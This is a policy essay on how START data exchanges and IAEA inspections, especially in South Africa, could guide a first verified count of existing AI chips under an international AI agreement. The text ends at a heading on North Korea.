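# Arms-control precedents for a baseline inventory of existing AI chips

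## What a baseline inventory is and why existing AI chips would need one

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running large AI models. Training the largest models takes thousands of these chips working together for months, so most proposals for an international agreement on dangerous AI development focus on controlling the chips. States would accept limits on computing power, or rules for using it above some threshold, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals into those that stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, those that bring newly made chips under monitoring, and those that find existing chips nobody is monitoring.

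New chips are easier to track than existing ones because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the factories need. A register that begins at the factory could record each new chip's path to a data centre, but it would omit the millions of chips that have already left. An agreement that did not count those chips would in practice restrict only future purchases. This gap would matter most if states also capped the production of new chips, as they would under two of the eight proposals, because the old stock would then supply much of the world's AI computing for years.

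Such an agreement would therefore need a baseline inventory, the first agreed count of a controlled item, against which inspectors check all later changes. Nuclear arms control has produced such counts in the START data exchanges between Washington and Moscow and in the initial declarations that states make to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The inventory starts from a declaration, a state's own report of what it holds, where, and in what quantity. Inspectors then have to establish both the declaration's correctness (whether the declared items are there and as described) and its completeness (whether the state left anything out).

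Suppose a state declares 10,000 AI chips at three data centres but keeps another 2,000 in a fourth building that it doesn't declare. Inspectors visit the three declared sites, count 10,000 chips, and match the serial numbers on a sample of them to the declaration. None of these checks can reveal the other 2,000. Over the next year the state buys 500 chips, scraps 200 and reports both honestly, so inspectors expect 10,300 and find 10,300. The count will keep matching the records every year, even though the records omit 2,000 chips.

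One way to catch the omission is to compare the declaration with sellers' records. If those records show that 12,000 chips entered the country before the agreement, the declaration is 2,000 short. Nuclear inspectors call this sort of comparison a material balance. They subtract what a state declares, has used up or has lost from what it produced or received, and the remainder is unaccounted for. For chips, the reliability of the comparison would depend on how good the sales records could be.

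### The size of the existing stock

The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Citing its data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of these to named companies and 1.12 million to Chinese customers, whom it does not break down by firm. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Much less is public about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 3 million of them, or 15% of the total, although it searched only for large sites.

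Despite the wording, the 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies hold just over 5%, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million, or 5.5%. The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*, put Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which also fits.

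Epoch AI also reports, in an overview for general readers, that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Both statements may be true if weaker and stronger models happened to average out at about one H100 each, or the overview may be using "chips" loosely. The difference matters for a baseline because a limit on computing power requires a figure in H100 equivalents, while an inspector counts physical chips. The two numbers can differ substantially. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s. A usable declaration would have to list physical chips by model, so that the H100 equivalents could be calculated from it.

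These estimates are still a rough measure of the sales side of a material balance. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The series starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Chip companies could produce far more accurate figures from their own order books, at least for the first buyer. But a vendor such as Nvidia often records the sale when it delivers to a server assembler, so the buyer on the invoice may not be the company that runs the chip.

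Ownership, on the other hand, is concentrated enough to make a first count easier. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, so their asset records would supply most of the count. Those records would not provide national totals, because a state declares what is on its territory and American cloud companies commonly build abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI released estimates of location based on customs records. By those estimates, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That is nearly double China's share of ownership, but the two figures measure different things, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips.

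Sales records are most misleading for smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about 3% of the world stock. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. Vendors sold these chips to someone, so the world total presumably already includes them, but under the wrong owner and country. Their current holders have strong reasons not to disclose them, and even a government that wanted to declare them honestly might not know where they all are.

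The stock is also growing fast. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. If that rate holds for the whole installed stock, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 will become about 50 million at the end of 2026. Each year of delay therefore makes the first count larger. A hidden million H100-equivalents would fall from 5% of the stock to 2% over that year, but better algorithms would let their owner do more with them every year.

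### The nuclear record

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to draw on nuclear experience here. Mauricio Baker wrote it mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. It covers three types of treaty. In nonproliferation treaties, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, declare their nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors. In the American-Soviet and later American-Russian arms limitation treaties, each side capped its missiles, bombers or warheads and checked the other's numbers, at first by satellite alone and later also through data exchanges and on-site inspections. Test bans rely on sensors that detect distant explosions and involve no inventory, so only the first two types are relevant to counting chips.

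Baker's main historical finding is that the strongest widely used verification system in each family of agreements has had no known major failure. For nonproliferation, that system is the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards supplemented by the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For the bilateral treaties, it is the regime of START, New START and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The few known attempts at serious violation under these systems all came to light.

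The weaker predecessors did worse at detecting secret facilities, a failure that matters for a first count. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons through such facilities while under comprehensive safeguards without the Additional Protocol, and those safeguards did not alert the IAEA. Its inspectors were checking declared sites, as their agreements intended. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors have therefore been very good at checking that declarations are correct, but have failed at checking that they are complete.

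"No known major failure" should also be read cautiously. The Additional Protocol dates only from the late 1990s, and Baker knows of just one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while under it. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force. Under the bilateral treaties, neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the worst violation, a hidden arsenal far above the limits, so nobody knows how well the monitoring would have worked against one. The one serious allegation of secret cheating concerned a Russian missile that breached the INF Treaty, and American officials raised it about five years after the missile's development began. Baker still tentatively judges the monitoring adequate.

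### What carries over to chips

Baker expresses "qualified optimism" based on this record, arguing that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI development that uses very large numbers of chips would shrink to ones that nuclear negotiators managed, if two preparations were made first. Engineers would have to develop ways of verifying hardware, once inspectors have access to it, that protect users' secrets, create no security holes and have an acceptable cost. Governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system with flexible powers, which they could extend quickly when the political will appeared.

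The second preparation has better historical support. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and later expanded to all declared facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A partial chip inventory that a few states started early would follow the same pattern. The precedents on secrecy are also encouraging. A chip inventory would reveal where data centres are, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

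Baker identifies several similarities between nuclear arms control and AI agreements. Both deal with dual-use equipment, whose legitimate users hold sensitive information, and both need rules that bind companies as well as governments. Agreements in either field could be bilateral or multilateral. Verification has to work even when a determined state tries to cheat, and it can help to have verified accounts of physical items, such as uranium or high-end chips.

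There are also four differences between nuclear and AI arms control. Negotiators of nuclear treaties had seen what the weapons could do, while some AI risks were still speculative when Baker wrote. AI inspectors may have to judge how a machine is being used from limited access to code, models or hardware, a task with no nuclear counterpart. The supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than that for uranium, which helps mainly with tracking new production. The fourth difference is the most serious problem for a baseline. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, so IAEA inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface and find traces of material that the state never declared. Baker sees no obvious analogue for AI. A chip leaves no comparable trace in a building after it is removed, so inspectors who arrive too late would have to rely on paperwork and witnesses.

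Baker reaches no conclusion on whether the amount of inspection would stay affordable or whether inspectors could do their work without seeing trade secrets.

Baker's paper has little about chips sold before a treaty. Its appendix on chip accounts assumes an agreement is already in force and that states report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. (A unique identifier is a serial number or other hard-to-copy feature that ties one physical item to one entry in a register.) Baker reasons that a chip at an undeclared site must have either come from secret production or been moved from a declared location. This is sound for chips made under the agreement, but a chip that a company bought in 2024 and its government never declared fits neither description. The scheme's checks on factories and shipments would miss it, though satellites, informants and challenge inspections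 (inspections at places the state did not declare) could still find it. The closest nuclear case is South Africa, which Baker mentions only in footnotes. In one, Baker credits the country's cooperative dismantling of its weapons programme with helping the IAEA learn what is required to verify that a state has no undeclared facilities.

Two years later, Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere published *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Taps and sensors sit outside the chip, so technicians could retrofit them to hardware already in service, although the strongest versions of the taps would need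 redesigned equipment around the chip. Chips whose built-in security is too weak for the first layer may need replacing. None of these devices existed in proven form when the report appeared, and Baker and colleagues expected the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research had advanced substantially.

A chip can be retrofitted only if someone knows where it is. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate goal, to verify that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that it could use for violations. This is the completeness problem again, but their report covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months and leaves smaller holdings alone. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, the layers that depend on people, could contribute soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear how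 well these would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

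## Declaring the stock: the START data exchanges and a register of chips

Inspectors can test a declaration only after a state has committed to figures they could prove wrong. The most detailed example of such a commitment comes from the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991. Each side had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to come down to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads.

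### What Washington and Moscow listed

The two governments entered their holdings in a Memorandum of Understanding that forms part of the treaty. According to the official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, they listed the number, type and location of their land-based and submarine-launched missiles, launchers, heavy bombers, support equipment and related facilities. They added technical data on each type, such as a missile's throw-weight (the payload it can carry) to the nearest 50 kilograms. They exchanged photographs on the day of signing and site diagrams a month later. The diagrams were drawn to scale and marked each facility's boundary and its road and rail entrances.

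All the figures were for a single day, 1 September 1990. Negotiators chose the date late that year to give each side time to study the other's data before signing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 2,246 American missiles and bombers with 10,563 warheads for that day, and 2,500 Soviet missiles and bombers with 10,271 warheads.

The memorandum's warhead totals were calculated by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by a number assigned to that type, ten for the Soviet SS-18 and three for the American Minuteman III. Nobody had counted the warheads themselves. A chip register could work the same way, with an agreed table to convert the count of each model into H100-equivalents. In START, the values for existing missile types were among the few entries that both sides formally accepted. A government had not agreed to most of the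 other figures it received and could challenge them later.

Because the declarations described holdings on a fixed date, the Soviet list included 12 missile launchers on a submarine that Moscow had eliminated before it signed. It also included 37 fixed test launchers, 12 more than the treaty would allow, so Moscow had to destroy the excess before the treaty took effect. A baseline has to record holdings that exceed the coming limits, and states will leave them out if they expect punishment for the excess. Smuggled chips would raise the same problem.

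Under START, each side had to give the other new figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, then every six months, and within five days of any event that changed the data. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed entry into force until 5 December 1994, when the 1990 figures were more than four years old.

### How inspectors tested the figures

Inspectors first had to be able to tell one type of missile or bomber from another. Between September 1991 and February 1992, each side exhibited its missiles and bombers so that the other could measure them and record their distinguishing features. Chip inspectors would need similar reference samples, since two models of very different capacity can look alike from outside the server.

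The count ran from 1 March to 28 June 1995. According to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997), American teams carried out 73 inspections in the former Soviet Union and escorted foreign teams on 36 in the United States. Together, the inspections covered more than 100 facilities. The two governments postponed one inspection because the site was close to the fighting in Chechnya.

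Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who ran the American inspection agency, described the procedure to reporters in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995). A team flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. Its hosts had nine hours to take the team there. Govan called the baseline a "100 percent inventory" and compared it to establishing the balance in a chequebook. The two sides would then adjust and spot-check it.

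The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives the annual quotas for those later checks: 15 visits to verify updated data or examine suspect sites, ten to count the warheads on selected missiles, and three to sites that a state had closed. Inspectors could make suspect-site visits only to facilities on an agreed list, to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there.

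Unannounced visits were effective because each side had declared its forces site by site. If a state declared only a national total of 50,000 chips, inspectors would have to find more than 50,000 across the country to show that the total was too low. If the state instead declared its chips by site, listing 3,000 in one building, inspectors who found 4,000 there would expose the error in one visit. A site list also makes any chip found at an unlisted address evidence of a false declaration, whatever the total.

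Serial numbers help catch a state that moves the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, because the same numbers would turn up twice. A detailed declaration is therefore useful even when it is false, since the state must keep the invented details consistent at every site without knowing where the inspectors will go next.

### Before and after START

START's negotiators had a smaller precedent in the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Over 60 days from 1 July 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty. By May 1991, Willford reports, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. After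 that, neither side was allowed any, so a single missile found anywhere would have been a violation. Under an agreement that caps chips without abolishing them, finding a chip would not by itself show a violation, so inspectors would have to check each one against the register.

New START, which took effect in 2011, gave a unique identifier to every missile and heavy bomber it covered, whereas START had required one mainly for mobile missiles. The two sides again exchanged data every six months. The annual inspection quota fell from 28 to 18, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the two quotas were equivalent. Ten of the 18 inspections could each verify data that had previously required two, and American teams had 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 sites in four countries under START.

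Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the legal duty to exchange data and admit inspectors. Both governments were left relying on their own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Old missile data remain partly useful after exchanges stop, since silos and submarines take years to build. A chip register would go out of date much sooner because the stock grows so fast.

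### A draft register for chips

The closest equivalent for chips is Article V of a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit large AI training runs and monitor the chips that could perform them. The paper rejects voluntary registration because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips.

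Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state would have to find every cluster of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, gather the chips into declared facilities and send a register to a new Coalition Technical Body. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and its interconnects, which link chips so they can work together on one task. START had no counterpart to the entry for interconnects. Interconnects matter because fast links make the same chips far more useful for a large training run.

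States would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for the Technical Body's approval. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until inspectors had supervised its destruction and the Technical Body had received a certificate. Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move the hardware to a bigger site and use it remotely.

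The threshold of 16 follows partly from the draft's limits on training, which require approval for runs above 10²² operations and prohibit most runs above 10²⁴. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them at half that rate would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore evade the approval rule, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

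Scher and colleagues also wanted the threshold to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, and they expect even this one to be challenging because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult to find. They acknowledge that the Technical Body might still have to lower it, perhaps to eight.

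Better algorithms would create a need to lower the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, about five H100-equivalents would do the work of 16 after one year, and fewer than two would after two years. They propose a separate ban on research that would improve the algorithms. Without that ban, the register would soon miss clusters as capable as those it was designed to cover.

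Scher and colleagues also describe a staged alternative, in which states would declare and centralise all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would suit the concentrated ownership of AI chips and give intelligence services time to improve their search for smaller sites. They acknowledge that it would also give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The staged version would probably be more useful for starting quickly than for finding a determined cheat.

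Unlike START, Article V does not set a common date for all the figures. Two honest states could therefore submit registers that describe different moments, and a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by about a third in 120 days. A chip in transit between the two states might appear in both registers or in neither. Negotiators could choose a date before signature, as they did in 1990, and exchange the data early enough to compare them with sales records. A date in the past would also make it harder to break up clusters after learning the threshold. Article V forbids this, but inspectors might struggle to prove it.

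### How far chips resemble missiles

START's declarations covered large objects that each side's satellites had watched for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Washington and Moscow got most of the information they needed from national technical means and supplemented it with data exchanges and inspections. The *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or using concealment that impeded them, though it allowed some accepted practices, such as covering weapons at missile bases. A government that left a field of silos out of its declaration would have expected the other to notice. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show the number or model of the chips inside.

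Mobile missiles are a better comparison for chips than silo missiles are, because a truck or train can carry them out of view. START added several safeguards for them, including a unique identifier for each missile. Launchers on trucks had to be based in areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten in each, and could leave only for specified kinds of movement. Foreign monitors watched the gates of assembly plants at Votkinsk in Russia and, for a few months, Pavlohrad in Ukraine. A state could choose how to scrap a silo missile, but it had to eliminate a mobile one by agreed procedures that the other side could inspect. The model agreement has a counterpart to each of these rules. However, the Soviet Union declared only 321 deployed mobile missiles in 1990, far fewer than the number of chips in one large data centre.

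Older inventories were shorter than START's. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers listed their capital ships and named the ones they would scrap. Battleships were easy to tell apart and had no commercial use. Chips are small, many owners use them for ordinary commercial work, and used ones can be resold several times. A chip's owner, the operator of the building that houses it and the customer who runs software on it may be three companies in three countries. A defence ministry could compile a START declaration from its own records, while a government declaring chips would have to compel private firms to report what they hold.

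The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to submit their first declarations within 30 days after it took effect for them, and they have declared 97 production facilities for chemical weapons. The convention also covers industrial chemicals with peaceful uses, so the United States passed a law in 1998 to bind private companies to it. Governments could impose reporting duties on chip owners in the same way, though those duties would work best on companies that have accounts to audit and could lose their business.

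### Secrecy

A chip register would show rivals how much computing power a company has, where its chips are and how it connects them. For a military cluster, the location alone could be sensitive. Baker replies that the superpowers disclosed even their nuclear weapon bases.

START's negotiators made those disclosures tolerable by limiting them. They gave most coordinates only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, roughly a nautical mile, because Soviet officials feared that more precise ones would have military value. Each side could publish the 1990 data except for the coordinates and site diagrams, which required the other's agreement. The negotiators also listed submarines under repair as being at their home bases, which kept foreign inspectors out of shipyards where sensitive equipment would have been hard to protect. They judged this acceptable because satellites could generally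 monitor the submarines.

START and other agreements also put private firms' secrets at risk by exposing defence contractors to foreign inspectors. Willford describes a Pentagon programme that assessed what visitors might learn at a company's site and advised the company on how to protect that information. For chips, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive facilities.

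Baker's comparison is convincing for locations, especially as many of the largest data centres are already publicly known, but weaker for the rest of the register. Satellites had already found most missile bases, so each side gave away little by listing them, whereas the type, number and interconnects of a company's chips would often be new to a rival. The draft's purpose also makes disclosure more dangerous. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that other states could more easily disable chips gathered in declared facilities if their owner broke the agreement. A government could reasonably read such a register as a list of targets. Under START, each side still had submarines that could leave their declared bases and disappear at sea. A state that had declared and gathered all its large clusters would have no comparable reserve.

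## Checking that a first declaration is complete: the IAEA in South Africa and North Korea

A government that fears its declaration will serve as a list of targets has a reason to leave something out. Satellites would have exposed most such omissions under START, but the IAEA has had to look for much smaller things. ISIS, a research group that studies nuclear proliferation, estimated that each South African bomb contained about 55 kilograms of uranium. That much uranium metal takes up only about three litres.

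### What a state reports and what inspectors check

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then sends an initial report, which *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) defines as the official list of all the state's nuclear material subject to safeguards. The report gives the holdings on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the state has 30 days to submit it.

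South Africa's 1991 report gave the quantity of each type of nuclear material at each facility, with annexes on the number and location of items, according to *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* (1995) by Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three IAEA safeguards officials. Inspectors turned this into an itemised list for every facility. Over several months, they examined the operators' accounts and measured the type and quantity of material. The opening figures changed as inspectors found errors and operators replaced some estimates with measurements. Even an honest first declaration of a large stock will probably need corrections.

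All of these checks test whether what a state has declared is correct. The IAEA's model agreement also gave the agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors visited declared facilities. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, its nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection, but hardly ever did. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who worked as an IAEA inspector, says this was because such a demand could cause a diplomatic crisis.

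Iraq showed how much this routine could miss. It had accepted comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, and inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors anywhere. They uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Australia's representative told the IAEA's governing board that Iraq had also produced and separated plutonium inside safeguarded facilities without declaring it. Iraq had refined uranium ore at a fertiliser plant in Al Qaim as well. Kelley writes that the United States knew about the plant and bombed it early in the war, but that the IAEA did not know about it.

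In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that special inspections could include places a state had not declared, according to a British government report to Parliament (Hansard, 1992). Around the same time, the agency's staff began to treat checking completeness as a separate task from checking correctness. Former IAEA officials recall in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections from the American national laboratory PNNL, that they debated whether correctness implied completeness and decided that it did not.

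### How a material balance works

The main tool for testing completeness was the material balance. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant doesn't create any uranium-235. It divides the incoming uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, known as the tails, so the amounts have to add up:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses

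In a hypothetical case, a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contained 700 kilograms of uranium-235. Almost all of the uranium came out as tails, which the operator believes contain 0.45% uranium-235, or about 450 kilograms. If losses were negligible, the other 250 kilograms should be in the enriched product, but the state declares only 225. The IAEA treats the missing 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

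Suppose a second measurement of the tails gives 0.475% instead of 0.45%. The tails then contain about 475 kilograms, the expected product falls to 225, and nothing is missing. A change of 0.025 percentage points has accounted for a bomb's worth of uranium, and an error in the other direction could hide as much. Even if the inspectors weighed the enriched uranium perfectly, an error in measuring the tails would make the balance wrong.

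### South Africa's initial report

South Africa had built six bombs and part of a seventh, using highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant near Pretoria that was outside IAEA safeguards. In November 1989 the government decided to stop production, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the weapons. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Technicians melted down the bomb cores and returned the last of the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state nuclear company, by 6 September. South Africa's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later.

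South Africa submitted its initial report on 30 October, giving its inventory as of 30 September 1991. The report listed hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium and did not mention the weapons programme. The corporation's head, Stumpf (1995), maintains that South Africa had no duty to disclose a programme it had already ended, because the treaty's obligations apply only from the date a state joins. The government had also prepared to deny that the programme ever existed. ISIS reports that workers at the bomb factory removed walls and broke up the concrete floor to reduce radioactivity to background levels.

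In September 1991, IAEA member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), a team of senior officials first received records from the pilot plant and found them insufficient. South Africa then supplied the accounts of both its enrichment plants, the history of all imported material and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The team checked the many records at random and looked closely at periods when output fluctuated.

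The declared stocks agreed with recorded production, imports and use, but the team found an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance at each plant. The likely cause was the same as in the example above. Operators had carefully measured the valuable enriched uranium but had no formal programme for measuring the tails, which managers considered nearly worthless.

The IAEA did not publish the size of the gap. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated it from South African figures, all but one of which South Africa had released. The pilot plant had left about 371 tonnes of tails containing on average 0.456% uranium-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Multiplying the tonnage by the standard deviation gives an uncertainty of about 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Doubling that for a 95% range gives 526 kilograms,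 the figure the corporation had calculated. The corporation added that this was more than five times the actual discrepancy, which must therefore have been below about 105 kilograms.

Cochran estimated that the plant's highly enriched uranium should have contained about 758 kilograms of uranium-235, so the uncertainty was more than two thirds of the amount inspectors were trying to verify. Measurement error could easily account for a gap of 105 kilograms, enough for about two bombs, but it could also hide a much larger stock. Cochran also noted that more accurate measurements might widen the gap as easily as close it.

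### Rebuilding the plant's history

The team returned to the records. Baeckmann and colleagues report that accounts of enriched uranium recovered by workers after the pilot plant closed helped to reduce the discrepancy substantially. The inspectors then estimated how much the plant could have produced. They went through several thousand operating records that showed, day by day, which separation units were working and how much uranium went in and came out. One inspector recalls in PNNL's collection that the team reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators.

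The estimate of capacity agreed with the declared output. This agreement was valuable because the estimate did not depend on the poorly measured tails. To hide a large quantity of enriched uranium, someone would have had to falsify years of daily logs so that they agreed with one another, with the electricity consumption and with the accounts. The inspectors considered that possibility. South Africa would not let the original records leave the country but gave the IAEA some samples. Specialists from several countries, including some from the FBI, dated the paper and ink, and all of them confirmed the dates on the records.

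The discrepancy at the second plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, came mostly from a bookkeeping error. To find it, the inspectors needed the accounts, the operating records and samples of the stored tails. For one period, the operating records showed far more uranium-235 going into the tails than the accounts did. The samples supported the operating records, and the inspectors found that the accountants had used inaccurate nominal values. Correcting these values removed most of the gap.

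Foreign governments had also told the IAEA about places that were not on South Africa's list. One was Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where inspectors in 1992 saw a corrugated metal building with a concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team took environmental samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test, but it had drilled two test shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s and, according to Stumpf, put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. This was apparently the building the inspectors saw.

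Something similar happened at Building 5000, near the main nuclear research centre. ISIS reports that the IAEA had learned of it from Western intelligence. South African officials described it as a disused research facility and did not mention that scientists had used it for an experiment on a bomb design. Both times, intelligence led the inspectors to the right buildings, but they did not learn what had happened inside.

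The 1992 report concluded that the team had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. This was accurate for nuclear material. But the inspectors privately suspected a weapons programme, because South Africa had declared a much larger stock of highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed.

### After de Klerk's disclosure

On 24 March 1993, de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and then dismantled nuclear weapons. Two IAEA inspectors were working on the discrepancy at the research centre that day, and they visited some of the weapons facilities the next day. Stumpf told ISIS that the government had kept silent partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

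The agency now had to find out whether all the bomb material had come back and whether the programme was over. It added weapons specialists to the team, which made three longer visits between April and August. The team went to the bomb factory, storage vaults, explosives ranges and other sites, including some that South Africa had not listed. South Africa filled the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete while inspectors watched.

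On 17 March De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before the speech. Inspectors could still trace the highly enriched uranium because records of its transfer and of the dismantling of the cores had survived, and both agreed with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. The surviving logbooks also listed unique identification numbers for bomb components, which inspectors matched to parts the South Africans had kept.

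The IAEA could not check other parts of the history in the same way. No records existed of how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme had received, because its managers had treated the material as ordinary metal. The IAEA could report only that it saw no indication of substantial amounts missing. Nor had anyone recorded how workers took apart the non-nuclear components of the first bomb or the experimental devices. Some of these records were never kept, so saving the shredded papers would not have filled every gap. Still, Kelley, who examined the weapons claims for the agency, lists preserving evidence until inspectors can analyse it as the first of six lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

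Nuclear secrecy makes that lesson harder to follow. The IAEA recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining archive after another three months, since the papers could have helped someone else build a bomb. Kelley adds that in the late 1990s the agency lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa, and that someone shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008. Later inspectors can read the agency's conclusions but can't retrace much of the work behind them.

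Those conclusions appeared in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). By then, inspectors had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites. The report found it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's possible output of highly enriched uranium was consistent with South Africa's initial report. It also found that all such uranium supplied to the weapons programme had returned to civilian control before safeguards began, and it gave no indication of undeclared facilities. Baeckmann and colleagues acknowledge that some uncertainty remained, as it always does when a large nuclear programme first comes under safeguards.

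VERTIC (2021), a British organisation that works on verifying treaties, calls the South African case the only practical attempt to verify how much fissile material an enrichment programme had produced outside international safeguards. The case shows that inspectors can reconstruct past production well enough to support a declaration, but not precisely enough to account for every bomb's worth of material.

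### North Korea's plutonium

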